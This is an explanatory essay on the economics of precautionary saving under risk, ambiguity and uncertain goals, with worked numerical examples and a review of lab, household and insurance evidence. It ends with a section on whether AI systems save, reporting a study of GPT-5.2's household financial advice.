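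Experiments give some support to the idea that prudence discourages protection. Peter's survey covers three laboratory studies that all found a negative effect of prudence on protection, and a flu vaccination study that found a weak one. In one of the laboratory studies, however, people's choices violated expected utility theory and were better explained by a model in which people misjudge probabilities. Peter considers the lack of empirical work the field's biggest shortcoming.

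### Rivals that alarm each other

The threats discussed so far do not react to what the agent does, but a rival does, and what protects one agent can threaten the other. Peter describes contests as the strategic counterpart of self-protection, because each side spends resources to improve its own odds, which worsens the other's.

Gordon Tullock's contest model is the simplest of these. Two risk-neutral rivals compete for something worth 100 units. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), and neither gets its spending back. The best reply to a rival that spends y is to spend

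√(100 × y) − y

If one rival spends 1 unit, the other's best reply is to spend 9. The best reply to 9 is 21, the best reply to 21 is about 24.8, and spending settles at 25 each. Together the rivals have then spent half the value of the prize, and their odds are still even. Escalation is limited in this model because, once one side spends more than 25, any further increase lowers the other's best reply, which is 21 against 49 and zero against 100.

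Prudent rivals spend less on the contest because every unit they spend would leave them even poorer if they lost. Suppose each rival has 200 units and the loser forfeits 100 of them. Two quadratic agents each spend 25, as risk-neutral ones would, while two logarithmic agents each spend 22.4 and two cubic agents each spend 26.9. This agrees with a 2010 result by Nicolas Treich, which Peter cites, that gives conditions under which risk aversion always reduces effort in such contests. Prudence plays an important part in that result.

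Unlike resources spent in a contest, a reserve still belongs to its owner afterwards. But it might also be usable against a rival, and the rival can't easily tell what it is for. Combining Tullock's formula with the saving problem shows how much this can matter. Suppose two agents with logarithmic utility each have 100 units today and will have either 150 or 50 tomorrow. Each agent's chance of being terminated overnight is 20% times the rival's share of their combined reserves, or 10% if their reserves are equal. Each regards termination as just as bad as living on a single unit.

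Each agent would save 7 units if its risk of termination were fixed at 10%, but 33.5 if the risk depended on the two agents' relative reserves. The extra saving protects neither agent, because their reserves are still equal and each still faces a 10% risk. Both would be better off if they agreed to hold 7 units each, but the agreement would be hard to keep. If one agent held 7, the other would do best to hold about 29, cutting its own risk to 4% and raising its rival's to 16%.

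The size of the effect depends on what the agents could lose and what their reserves consist of. If the stronger side could destroy the other agent's reserve but not the agent itself, each would save 9.3 units, less than the 11.24 they would save in complete safety. If the agents stored something they could only eat, a larger store would not endanger anyone, and each would go back to saving 7 units against the same 10% risk.

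## What if the agent does not know the odds, or what it will want?

The agents so far have known the exact odds, such as a 10% chance of thieves or an equal chance that a delivery would be 150 or 50. Real agents usually have to estimate the odds, and they may also be unsure what they will want later. Either kind of uncertainty can lead an agent to save more, but neither always does.

### Putting odds on the odds

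Suppose the logarithmic agent has 100 units today, will receive either 150 or 50 tomorrow, and thinks the chance of receiving 50 is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. If it follows the rules of probability, it averages these to 50% and saves 11.24 units, the same amount it would save for a single draw with odds it knew to be even.

It does make a difference when the agent is unsure of the average. The variance it faces is then

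variance around each possible average + variance of the average itself

The earlier agent with γ = 2, whose consumption averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, has a precautionary premium of about 6 units when it knows that average. If its estimate of the average has a standard deviation of 15, the total variance is 400 + 225 = 625, and the premium is about 9.4. Learning reduces only the 225. After ten independent observations, it has fallen to 34 and the premium to 6.5, but more data cannot bring the premium below 6.

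Doubt about the average matters more over long periods, because good and bad luck partly cancel while an error in the estimated average recurs every day. Over 100 days, if the daily shocks are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 200 units for an agent that knows the average and about 1,500 for one that doesn't.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, study a household that has to learn how long good and bad times last. They take the true odds from US recessions since 1947, which give an expansion a 1.45% chance of ending each month and a recession a 9.7% chance. The household also considers it possible that the chances are 20% and 30%. Under one set of starting beliefs, it consumes 12.4% less in the first month than a household that knows the true odds, and under another, 17.2% less.

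The household learns fairly fast. Each month that an expansion continues is 1.23 times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the rival one, so a household that began undecided would be about 92% sure of the truth after a year of unbroken expansion. Its motive for extra saving fades, but it still has the wealth it built up. In Ma and Zhang's simulations, the learning household eventually consumes more than the informed one, and its consumption varies less.

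The 12.4% and 17.2% figures overstate the effect of doubt about the odds alone. The rival hypothesis is wrong and, in an expansion, too pessimistic. An undecided household puts the monthly chance that an expansion ends at 10.7%, about seven times the true figure, so much of its saving comes from pessimism. Comparing it with a household that is certain of the averaged odds would better isolate the effect of doubt. The recessions in the model are also extremely harsh, with average earnings below 1% of their level in an expansion.

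During a recession, the rival hypothesis implies a quick recovery, so poor households in the model consume slightly more than informed ones. Richer households still consume less, because frequent switching between good and bad times makes their long-run income and returns riskier.

### Planning for the worst plausible odds

Economists use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The averaging agent treats ambiguity like any other risk, but an agent might be more cautious. In a model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across all the odds the agent considers possible. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) presents this model alongside its main rivals.

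The table shows how much the logarithmic, quadratic and cubic agents save if they plan in this way. A negative number means borrowing.

| Plausible chance of receiving 50 | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 11.24 | 0 | −6.25 |
| 40% to 60% | 14.6 | 5 | −1.3 |
| 30% to 70% | 17.63 | 10 | 4.17 |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

However much the agent saves, it is worse off if the small delivery is more likely, so it plans for the highest probability in the range. This can raise saving even without prudence. At a 70% chance of receiving 50, the average delivery is 80 units, and the quadratic agent saves 10 units, just as it would if it were certain of 80. The logarithmic agent saves 17.63 units, of which 10 make up for the lower average and 7.63 are a response to the remaining risk. An observer who knew that the odds were even would call all 17.63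 units precautionary.

In the last row, the agents save as if the worst outcome were certain, which is the most that any risk can make them save. How much they save therefore depends almost entirely on the width of the range, which the model does not specify. Experience can narrow the range. After 100 deliveries, half of them small, a reasonable range would be 40% to 60%.

Worst-case planning makes an agent save less if it is unsure how safe its reserve is. Suppose the logarithmic agent knows that the two deliveries are equally likely, but knows only that the chance of thieves taking its whole reserve is between 0% and 25%. It plans for 25% and saves nothing. If it planned for the middle of the range, 12.5%, it would save about 5.9 units.

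#### Ambiguity prudence

The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff and colleagues is a milder approach. The agent calculates its expected utility under each hypothesis and applies a second function, φ, to each result. It then averages the transformed values, weighted by the probability it gives each hypothesis. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes ambiguity, much as a concave u makes it dislike risk.

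Suppose the logarithmic agent gives equal weight to a 30% and a 70% chance of receiving 50, and that φ(U) = −exp(−kU), where U is expected utility. The agent averages φ over the two hypotheses, then converts the result back into utility so that tomorrow is on the same scale as today. It saves 11.24 units when k is close to zero, 13.7 when k is 2 and 17.3 when k is 10. As k grows, the agent acts more as if the bad hypothesis were more likely, and its saving approaches the worst-case planner's 17.63.

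With other choices of φ, saving may also change how much ambiguity bothers the agent, because it improves the agent's prospects under every hypothesis. The agent has another reason to save if better prospects make ambiguity easier to bear, but a reason to save less if they make it harder to bear, which can offset the effect of its pessimism. *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity* concludes that ambiguity can either reinforce or counteract the usual effects of risk.

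Berger (2014), in *Precautionary saving and the notion of ambiguity prudence*, gives conditions under which ambiguity about future wealth leads to extra saving, and calls the corresponding attitude "ambiguity prudence". In the standard model, where utility adds up over time, a convex φ′ is not enough to produce this saving, even though ordinary prudence requires only a convex u′. Ambiguity aversion must not increase as prospects improve, and a convex φ′ does not guarantee this. Peter (2019), in *Revisiting precautionary saving under ambiguity*, finds that a convex φ′ is not even necessary when utility does not add up over time. Suen, in *Precautionary Saving Behaviour under Ambiguity*, separates attitudes to risk, ambiguity and time, and finds that all three jointly determine saving. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* calls the interaction between u and φ in the smooth model opaque, which seems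 fair. It is much easier to see what a worst-case planner will do and why.

#### An imaginary opponent

A worst-case planner takes every hypothesis inside its range equally seriously and ignores everything outside. Robust control, which economists borrowed from engineering, replaces this cutoff with a penalty that grows as a hypothesis moves further from the planner's own model. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999) applied the method to saving and introduced the idea with Descartes's malignant being, who tries to deceive him about everything.

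The agent in Luo, Nie and Young (2014) has a best guess about how its income behaves but does not fully trust it. It imagines an opponent that can shift the average of each income shock, subject to a penalty that rises with the square of the shift, and it chooses the plan that does best against this opponent. Luo, Nie and Young describe this as a game against a malevolent nature. The more the agent distrusts its best guess, the smaller the penalty for a given shift.

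QuantEcon's lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* uses quadratic utility, under which uncertain income alone would produce no precautionary saving. An agent that doubts its model of income does save as a precaution, because the imagined opponent makes future income look worse on average. In the lecture's example, a trusting agent with a discount factor (beta) of 0.95 and a doubtful one with a beta of about 0.92 can make exactly the same choices, so someone who saw only how much an agent saved could not tell whether doubt or patience was the reason.

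The opponent harms the agent mostly through permanent shocks, because a reserve easily absorbs temporary ones. In the example, permanent shocks are only half as large as temporary shocks but cause 99% of the variation in consumption.

There are two limits on how much doubt makes sense. Beyond a certain point, the opponent becomes so powerful that the problem has no solution. The other limit is statistical. At 60% of the maximum doubt in the example, a test to distinguish the agent's best guess from the opponent's version would be wrong about a third of the time with 40 quarters of data, but only 2% of the time with 160 quarters. Hansen and colleagues suggested that a doubt is plausible if this error rate is above 20%, so this amount of doubt is sensible after ten years of data but hard to justify after forty.

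### Not knowing what it will want

Even an agent that knows its odds exactly may not know its future goals. How this affects its saving depends on what it doesn't know about them.

#### How much the future will matter

Suppose the agent doesn't know how much weight tomorrow's utility will deserve. It maximizes

u(y₀ − s) + E[w × u(y₁ + s)]

where w is an uncertain weight that averages 1. If w is independent of income, and the agent has nothing left to decide once it learns w, the average of the product is just the average utility. The logarithmic agent still saves 11.24 units, even if tomorrow is equally likely to count double or not at all.

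The amount saved depends heavily on whether w is independent of the delivery. If w is 1.5 when the delivery is 50 and 0.5 when it is 150, the agent saves 19.0 units, because its resources are scarce when it cares most. If the weights are swapped, it saves nothing.

#### How much it will need

An agent may instead be unsure how much it will need. Suppose it is certain to receive 100 units tomorrow, but its needs are equally likely to be 50 units above or below usual. An agent that receives 100 and needs 50 more than usual is in the same position as one that receives 50 and has its usual needs. So the logarithmic agent again saves 11.24 units, and everything about prudence and income risk applies here too. Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Optimal consumption and the timing of the resolution of uncertainty*, mention this reinterpretation of their model, in which an unknown future taste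 enters as u(c + y).

Uncertain needs can add to an uncertain income or cancel it. The logarithmic agent that will receive 150 or 50 and also has uncertain needs of this size saves

- 0 units if its needs are high exactly when its income is high
- 28.1 units if the two are independent
- 36.6 units if its needs are high exactly when its income is low.

#### How much would be enough

Some goals can be completed, such as filling a tank. An agent that knew the tank's size would hold exactly enough to fill it.

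If it doesn't know the size, an extra unit in reserve is useful only if the tank turns out to be larger than what the agent already holds. The agent should therefore keep adding units until

chance of needing one more unit = cost of holding it ÷ its value if needed

Suppose the need is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. The last column is for an agent that does not know whether the standard deviation is 20 or 40 and considers the two equally likely.

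| Cost relative to value | Reserve if the standard deviation is 20 | Reserve if it is 20 or 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 133 | 152 |
| 0.1% | 162 | 215 |

This agent's utility is a straight line up to a cap, so it isn't prudent in the ordinary sense. It still holds up to 62% more than it expects to need, because a spare unit costs so little compared with running short. If the cost were above 50%, uncertainty would make it hold less than it expects to need. At 80%, for example, it would hold only 83 units and probably fall short.

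With a normal distribution, the reserve grows without limit as the storage cost approaches zero, but it grows slowly. At a cost of one millionth of the value, the reserve is only 195 units when the standard deviation is 20. If the agent knows that no tank holds more than 150 units, it never keeps more than 150, however low the cost. The last column shows that ignorance of the odds matters most when the cost is low, because the agent is then preparing for very rare needs, and the size of the reserve depends heavily on its estimate of the spread.

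### Keeping options open

Uncertainty about goals more reliably affects what an agent stores than how much it stores. Suppose an agent will want either fuel or timber tomorrow, with equal chances. If it stores 100 units of fuel, it has 100 useful units half the time and none otherwise. If it stores 50 units of each, it always has 50 useful units. If it stores enough money to buy 100 units but loses 20% in the exchange, it always has 80. An agent that knew it would want fuel would have no reason to accept the 20% loss.

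Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how to recognize such an agent from its choices between menus, which are sets of items from which it will later pick one. An agent that knows its future taste values a menu only for its best item, so it values two menus combined no more than the better of the two. An agent with a preference for flexibility may strictly prefer the combined menu to either one. Kreps proved that such an agent behaves as if it were uncertain about its future tastes and valued a menu by adding up the utility of the best item under each taste it might have.

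The words "as if" matter. The agent's choices fit a story about unknown tastes, but they don't prove that it has any such thoughts.

Kreps's theorem covers a single later choice. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends it to repeated decisions such as consumption and saving, where the agent is unsure how much it will want to consume immediately in each period. A larger reserve always offers a larger menu, because the agent could leave the extra units unused. This shows that having more wealth tomorrow is no worse than having less, but not how much the agent should give up today to get it.

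If an agent can convert its reserve into whatever turns out to be useful, each stored unit is more valuable, which works like a higher return on saving. A higher return makes a CRRA agent that lives entirely on its savings save less if γ is above 1, so this flexibility can reduce how much the agent stores.

### Does expecting to learn raise saving?

An agent that expects news might wait for it, which usually means keeping resources unspent. Suppose a risk-neutral agent can use a unit today for a value of 1. Tomorrow it could instead put the unit into a safe project worth 0.8 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 1.6 or 0.2. Without news, the best it can expect tomorrow is 0.9, so it uses the unit today. If it will learn the risky project's value before choosing, it can expect 1.2, so it keeps the unit.

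Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved some general results of this kind. If an agent can either commit permanently or leave the choice open, the prospect of better information never makes it more willing to commit, because it can't use the information after committing. Similarly, a planner that can turn farmland into highways but not back again will pave less today if it expects to learn more about whether people will want farmland or highways.

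Epstein shows that expecting news doesn't always make an agent consume less now, even though consumption is irreversible too. Consuming less today leaves the agent with more to use tomorrow, but news also changes how well it will use what it has, which can make it feel rich enough to consume more now.

#### Early news about income

An agent usually saves less if it will learn about its future income sooner. Suppose the logarithmic agent lives for three days and receives 100 units on each of the first two and either 150 or 50 on the third. If it will learn the third day's income only on that day, it saves 7.3 units on the first day. If it will find out before the second day, it saves only 4.1, because it can spread the gain or loss over two days.

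Eeckhoudt and colleagues prove that early news reduces saving for every prudent agent if beta times R is 1. With HARA utility, the result holds for any beta and R. If neither condition holds, prudence does not guarantee the result. In their counterexample, a very impatient agent would consume little on the last day, and it is not at all prudent when consumption is low. Early news lets it move part of the risk to the day before, when it consumes more and is prudent, so it saves slightly more. They warn that their results may fail if the early news is only partly informative.

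#### Prudence and twice risk aversion

An agent can also learn from news how best to use its resources. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask whether a society should use less of a possibly toxic product while scientists are still finding out how harmful it is. Using the product today leaves a residue that does damage later, so using less now is a form of saving. Society learns something about the damage before it decides how much to use later.

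They find that better information leads to more restraint today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

P > 2A

A short calculation for small risks shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose that tomorrow the agent can take on as much as it likes of an opportunity whose gain per unit has a small average, μ, and a variance of σ². The best amount is about μ/(Aσ²). This raises average consumption by μ²/(Aσ²), which lowers marginal utility by a proportion of μ²/σ². But it also adds a variance of μ²/(A²σ²), which raises average marginal utility by a proportion of (μ²/σ²) × P/(2A). The net change is

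(μ²/σ²) × (P/(2A) − 1)

News makes μ more variable as seen today, which raises the average of μ². If the agent would otherwise act on μ = 1, but will now learn whether μ is 0 or 2, the average of μ² doubles. The opportunity becomes more valuable, so the agent feels richer. The agent also takes more risk, so a prudent agent wants a larger reserve. The second effect is stronger exactly when P exceeds 2A.

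This condition is demanding. With CRRA utility, it holds only if γ is below 1. Logarithmic utility is the borderline case, in which learning has no effect. A CARA agent has P equal to A, so expecting to learn makes it save less. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. With γ = 2, the value Ma and Zhang use, expecting to learn would reduce saving.

Logarithmic utility is also the borderline when an agent expects to learn its own goals. Suppose an agent has 300 units to use over three days, and the third day is equally likely to count double or not at all. If the agent will find out only after the second day, it uses 100 units on the first day. If it will find out before the second day, it uses 82.9 units on the first day with γ = 0.5, still 100 with logarithmic utility, and 105.3 with γ = 2.

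For HARA utility, the condition determines whether better information increases or reduces restraint, whatever the risk. For other utility functions, Gollier and colleagues prove it only for small risks and for damage that can take just two values. Outside those cases, they show that there is always one situation in which better information increases restraint and another in which it reduces it. The condition also assumes that the agent chooses its exposure after the news arrives, so it does not apply to the three-day agent waiting to hear about its income. That agent saves less when the news comes early, even if its γ is 0.5.

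Irreversibility strengthens the case for restraint, though not for every agent. Gollier and colleagues add the rule that society can't remove the product faster than it decays, and simulate a signal that shifts even odds to 70–30. With γ = 0.5, the signal reduces use today from 10 units to 4 without the rule and to less than 2 with it. A society with logarithmic utility doesn't change its use today in response to the signal without the rule, but reduces it with the rule. With γ = 2, the two effects oppose each other, and better information can either raise or lower use today, depending on how good the information already is.

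## Do people save more when their future is less certain?

In laboratory experiments, people usually save more when their income becomes riskier. But published estimates of how much of households' actual wealth is precautionary range from almost nothing to more than half. The same bank balance could reflect prudence, patience, a plan to buy a house or a dislike of debt, so economists have also tried to measure prudence directly by asking people to choose between lotteries.

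### Prudence in lottery choices

Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger defined prudence as a preference about where to place a risk, which makes it easy to test. *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions* (Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2011), a working paper for a 2014 article, includes a question in which a person has an even chance of getting €90 or €60. The person must also choose which of the two amounts comes with a coin flip that wins or loses €20. Adding the flip to the €90 is the prudent choice, because the worst result is then €60 instead of €40.

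Noussair and colleagues put five such questions to 3,457 members of a representative Dutch internet panel and to 109 students. Participants with real stakes each had a one in ten chance of receiving the outcome of one of their choices.

| Participants | Stakes | Prudent choices out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,054 panel members | Real | 3.39 |
| 342 panel members | Real, with a much smaller coin flip | 3.34 |
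| 1,066 panel members | Hypothetical | 3.43 |
| 995 panel members | Hypothetical, 150 times larger | 3.47 |
| 109 students | Real | 4.45 |

Someone who chose at random would make 2.5 prudent choices on average. The overall average was 3.45, so about 69% of choices were prudent. Whether the money was real and how much was at stake made little difference.

Another question tested whether people's relative prudence is above 2, the threshold above which risky returns raise the saving of someone who lives only on savings. People chose between gambling half their money at even odds when they had €50 and doing so when they had €30. A logarithmic agent, whose relative prudence is exactly 2, would be indifferent. About 61% of people preferred to gamble when they had €50, which implies a relative prudence above 2 if they maximize expected utility. When Noussair and colleagues fitted standard utility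 functions to all the answers, they estimated relative prudence at between 1.68 and 2.24, so the logarithmic agent of the earlier sections matches the average person in this experiment quite well.

The answers also helped to predict people's finances. Each additional prudent choice was associated with 11% to 25% more wealth, depending on the statistical model. More prudent people were more likely to have a savings account and less likely to have unpaid credit card debt. Risk aversion predicted none of these once the model included prudence, which fits the theory well. The published version (2014) also reports a positive correlation between prudence and saving.

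More educated people were both more prudent and richer, so the link between prudence and wealth doesn't show that prudence made people wealthier. When Noussair and colleagues controlled for education and similar factors, the link weakened, and it was no longer statistically significant among people who managed their household's finances. The test may also partly measure how well people understand lotteries. Students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made more prudent choices, and anyone who guessed because they were confused would look less prudent than most people.

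### Saving decisions in the laboratory

Some experiments study saving directly, rather than through choices between lotteries, by giving people an income and letting them decide how much to keep for later. In *Prudential Saving*, Bostian and Heinzel (2011) paid 20 students on two visits, between two days and two weeks apart. The students chose how much of the first payment to save in up to 60 scenarios, in which either the second payment or the interest rate was uncertain. Bostian and Heinzel used these choices to estimate each student's prudence with Kimball and Weil's formula, which separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. Relative prudence averaged 3.90 and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.82. The average covers only 15 students, because the estimation failed for three and two others were extreme outliers.

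This is weak evidence that people are prudent, because the statistical model assumes prudence. The estimates also depend on the researchers' guess about how much the students were spending outside the laboratory, and a different guess changed many of the estimates substantially.

The students saved more than half of their first payment on average, but probably not mainly because of the uncertainty. Their savings earned about 20% interest in two weeks at most. Suppose a logarithmic agent had $108 of its own to spend around each visit, the amount that Bostian and Heinzel assumed for the shortest delay. It would save 53% of a $20 payment even if it knew that the second payment would also be $20.

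Dhami, Hajimoladarvish and Georgalos (2023), in *Precautionary Savings, Loss Aversion, and Risk*, removed this motive by paying no interest. They asked 79 students in Britain to divide an income between the present and a month later, when they would face a further gain or loss. In 46% of the choices, students planned to consume less now than they could expect to consume later, which the researchers classify as precautionary saving. In 18% they planned to consume equal amounts, and in the other 36% to consume more now.

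These percentages are hard to interpret, because a student who chose carelessly would often be classified as precautionary by chance. The students saved more when the possible gains and losses became larger but the average stayed the same, which is better evidence of precautionary saving.

The same experiment suggests why some people save too little. Most of the students were loss-averse, meaning a loss bothered them more than an equal gain pleased them. Saving means accepting a sure cut in consumption now to soften a loss that may never come. Dhami and colleagues found that loss-averse students saved less overall, although they responded more strongly than others when the risk increased.

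#### Paying people to be prudent

Experimenters can also give people a utility function by paying them according to one. In *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*, Duffy and Orland (2025) had 150 students play 30 "lives" of three periods each. Earnings depended on the logarithm of consumption in each period, so to earn the most, a student had to act like the logarithmic agent. The experiment therefore tests whether people can work out how much to save, rather than whether they are naturally prudent.

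Students' income averaged 70 units per period, varying between 60 and 80 for some and between 35 and 105 for others. Those with the riskier income saved about 7 units more in the first period. They were right to save more, but they saved too much, since a logarithmic agent that was free to borrow would save only about 3 units more. Even so, the students' first-period mistakes lowered their earnings only slightly, and they earned around 95% or more of the maximum.

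Much of the extra saving may have come from a reluctance to borrow. Suppose a person has no prudence, saves two thirds of any first-period income above 70, and refuses to borrow when income is below 70. This person saves about 1.7 units on average with the safer income and 5.8 with the riskier one, because a wider range of incomes brings larger surpluses. Refusing to borrow can therefore cause people to save about 4 units more when income is riskier, even without prudence. Duffy and Orland found that a model of people who never borrow fitted the data best when income was very risky.

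Debt aversion might also explain why a different prediction failed. In theory, people who know they won't be able to borrow in the second period should save more in the first. The students saved slightly less, though the difference was not significant and the experiment was too small to test this prediction well. If the students wouldn't have borrowed anyway, a ban on borrowing would have given them little reason to save more.

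### Why household data are hard to read

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually compare households with riskier incomes to households with safer ones. A 2019 survey quoted by Ventura and Horioka finds "robust and convincing results" that a precautionary motive exists but no consensus about its size. They list several estimates of the share due to this motive, including 56% of household saving in the United States, more than 60% in the United Kingdom, and 32% to 50% of the wealth in an American sample.

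Other estimates are tiny. Bostian and Heinzel cite a 1993 study by Karen Dynan that put relative prudence in the United States at about 0.15. That is hard to believe, because relative prudence is γ + 1 with CRRA utility, so a value below 1 would mean people enjoy risk. Other researchers who allowed for borrowing limits got a higher estimate of about 0.84 to 1.09, still well below what people's lottery choices suggest.

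#### Cautious people choose safe jobs

People partly choose how much risk they face, which can hide precautionary saving or even make uncertainty seem to reduce saving. Suppose the logarithmic agent and the imprudent cubic agent each have 100 units today. Each can take a job that will certainly pay 100 tomorrow or one that is equally likely to pay 160 or 60. The logarithmic agent chooses the safe job and saves nothing. The cubic agent chooses the risky job, because it pays 10 units more on average, and borrows about 11 units.

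The logarithmic agent would save about 6 units if it had to take the risky job. Because this prudent agent has already avoided the risk, someone comparing the two could wrongly conclude that uncertainty makes people save less.

Noussair and colleagues found that people in the Dutch panel who were more risk-averse also tended to be more prudent. Those who made no cautious choices in the test of risk aversion averaged 2.27 prudent choices out of five, while those who made only cautious choices averaged 3.87. This suggests that the people with the strongest reason to save against a risk are also the most likely to avoid it.

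In 2005, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln used German reunification to get around this problem. East Germans had chosen their occupations under a system in which income risk differed little between jobs. After 1990, some had secure civil service jobs while others could be laid off, so their new risks did not reflect how cautious they had been when choosing their work. The two economists concluded that self-selection into safe jobs is important and makes precautionary saving look smaller than it otherwise would.

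#### Other sources of error

Business owners can instead bias the estimates upward. Their incomes vary a lot and they tend to be wealthy, but much of their wealth is the business itself, not a reserve against bad years. In a 2010 paper, Erik Hurst and colleagues argued that some of the largest American estimates came from pooling business owners with everyone else, and that precautionary wealth was modest once they treated the two groups separately.

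Income can also vary predictably, as it does for a seasonal worker who earns more every summer. This worker's summer saving isn't precautionary, but a researcher with only income records can't easily tell the worker from someone whose pay depends on luck.

Asking people how uncertain they feel avoids this problem, but in the Netherlands the two methods used to give conflicting results. Mastrogiacomo and Alessie found that they give similar results once the uncertainty of the second earner's income is included. A couple with two jobs can rely on one income if the other falls, so one person's pay is a poor guide to the household's risk.

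Ventura and Horioka suggest that estimates also differ because people can trade financial assets, which can remove the usual link between income risk and saving.

Some recent findings support the idea that people save toward a target reserve more than the idea that income risk determines its size. Duffy and Orland cite a 2025 study by Tullio Jappelli and Luigi Pistaferri in which people raised their target wealth roughly in proportion to their permanent income, as the buffer stock theory predicts. They also cite a 2015 study by Scott Fulford, which found that income uncertainty did not affect households' liquid savings and that people preferred to save for unexpected expenses. The possibility of an unexpected expense can motivate precautionary saving just as the possibility of losing income can, so Fulford's result may mean that many researchers have been measuring the wrong risk.

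### When uncertainty changes

Researchers can learn more if something changes people's uncertainty without changing their job or character. Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024) did this in a randomized experiment on European households, described in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*. They told some households how fast the economy would probably grow, how uncertain that growth was, or both. They then compared these households' later spending with that of households that were told nothing.

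Bad news and uncertainty usually occur together, so people who feel uncertain often also expect lower growth. The researchers varied information about growth and uncertainty separately, so they could estimate the effect of uncertainty with expected growth held constant. They found that households that became more uncertain cut their total monthly spending for months, across many kinds of purchases, including large durable goods. An earlier version of the paper also found that uncertain households were less inclined to invest in mutual funds.

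This is the strongest evidence that uncertainty itself makes households spend less, because the experiment randomized which information each household received. But the experiment's main outcome is spending, not saving. If a household's income stays the same, spending less means saving more, though possibly only for a while. Someone who puts off buying a car may just be waiting until the outlook is clearer. Households also cut spending on everyday goods and services, which waiting explains less well, so some of the response was probably precautionary.

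Real disasters are harder to interpret because they change many things at once. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) examines households after an Italian earthquake and finds that those affected saved less, although the earthquake had probably made them more uncertain. They expected incomes similar to those of comparable households, so an expectation of better pay does not explain the lower saving. They did expect higher returns on savings and shares, but their preferences over time were close to logarithmic, so higher returns should have had little effect on how much they saved.

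The paper's main explanation is that the earthquake changed how heavily people discounted the future. They might also have expected shorter lives, which would reduce saving for the same reason that fear of nuclear war would. The result shows only that something else outweighed the precautionary motive, not that the motive was absent. Still, it counts against the expectation that frightening events make people save more.

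### What insurance does to reserves

If people save against risks, they should save less when someone else covers those risks. Suppose the logarithmic agent has 100 units today and will receive 100 tomorrow, but has a 10% chance of a medical bill of 60 tomorrow. Without insurance, the agent saves 6.1 units. If a public programme covers the bill for free, the agent saves nothing. If the agent instead pays a fair premium of 6 units tomorrow for full insurance, it saves 3 units to spread that cost over both days.

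Two studies of public health insurance found effects consistent with precautionary saving. Jonathan Gruber and Aaron Yelowitz reported in 1999 that Medicaid, the American programme for people with low incomes, led eligible households to hold less wealth. In 2003, Shin-Yi Chou, Jin-Tan Liu and James Hammitt found that households in Taiwan saved less after the government introduced national health insurance in 1995.

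Neither effect measures precautionary saving alone. In the example, free insurance reduces saving by 6.1 units, but only about half of this comes from removing the uncertainty, and the rest comes from removing the bill's average cost. Medicaid has also had rules that excluded people with too many assets. Such a rule gives people a reason to spend down their savings even if they face no risk, and Gruber and Yelowitz found a larger effect where it applied.

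### Why do many households hold almost no reserve?

If most people are prudent, it is puzzling that so many have little money to fall back on. Duffy and Orland cite estimates that 19% of American households can't borrow as much as they would like, and that more than 66% might be in this position. These households should have the strongest reason to build up a reserve.

But a household can respond to uncertainty without having any savings. Suppose the logarithmic agent has only 50 units today and will receive 150 or 50 tomorrow. If it were certain to receive 100, it would borrow 25. Because of the uncertainty, it borrows only 11. By the usual definition it has done 14 units of precautionary saving, yet it is in debt. If it could not borrow, it would consume all 50 units with or without the uncertainty.

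Impatience is another explanation. The logarithmic agent that might lose its daily deliveries of 100 units had a target reserve of 319 units when beta was 0.95. The target falls to 83 units when beta is 0.9 and to 19 when beta is 0.8, although the agent is equally prudent in each case. Real people may also be present-biased, which means they intend to save but change their minds when the time comes. In the British experiment, students with this tendency were less likely to save as a precaution.

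Public support can also make saving pointless for people with low incomes. Suppose a welfare programme raises anyone with less than 70 units tomorrow, counting savings, to 70. The agent with 100 units today and either 150 or 50 tomorrow would save 11.24 units without the programme. With it, the agent saves nothing, because in the bad case each unit saved would reduce the payment by one unit. In 1995, Glenn Hubbard, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes proposed this as a reason many poorer Americans accumulate so little.

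Noussair and colleagues found that less educated people made fewer prudent choices, and suggest that differences in prudence might explain part of the same pattern. This is possible, but the differences they measured were fairly small within the general population. Someone who earns little also has less money to save, however prudent they are.

Other households have wealth but can't easily spend it. Duffy and Orland cite an estimate that 82% of American homeowners would be better off if they took on more mortgage debt and held the money as liquid savings. A family like this may own a valuable house and still struggle to pay for a broken boiler.

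## Do current AI systems save against uncertainty?

Language models readily advise people to build up savings, and they recommend saving more when someone mentions a recession. But a model that gives this advice won't necessarily hold back resources of its own. Researchers have measured in detail the advice models give. They have also measured how models choose between gambles, mostly with tests that can detect risk aversion but not prudence. The evidence on what AI agents keep in reserve while they work is mostly indirect.

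### Advice to households

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and simulated people who followed its advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation matched each simulated person with a request from a similar participant and changed the figures to fit the simulated person's current situation. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts, and the simulation then drew pay, job losses and investment returns at random.

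Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas over 20% of the survey's real respondents in every age group had less than that. Liquid savings came up in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers, though only 6% of respondents had mentioned them. The recommended saving rate was about 4 percentage points higher for people whose requests mentioned the state of the economy, usually fears about inflation or recession, than for otherwise similar people.

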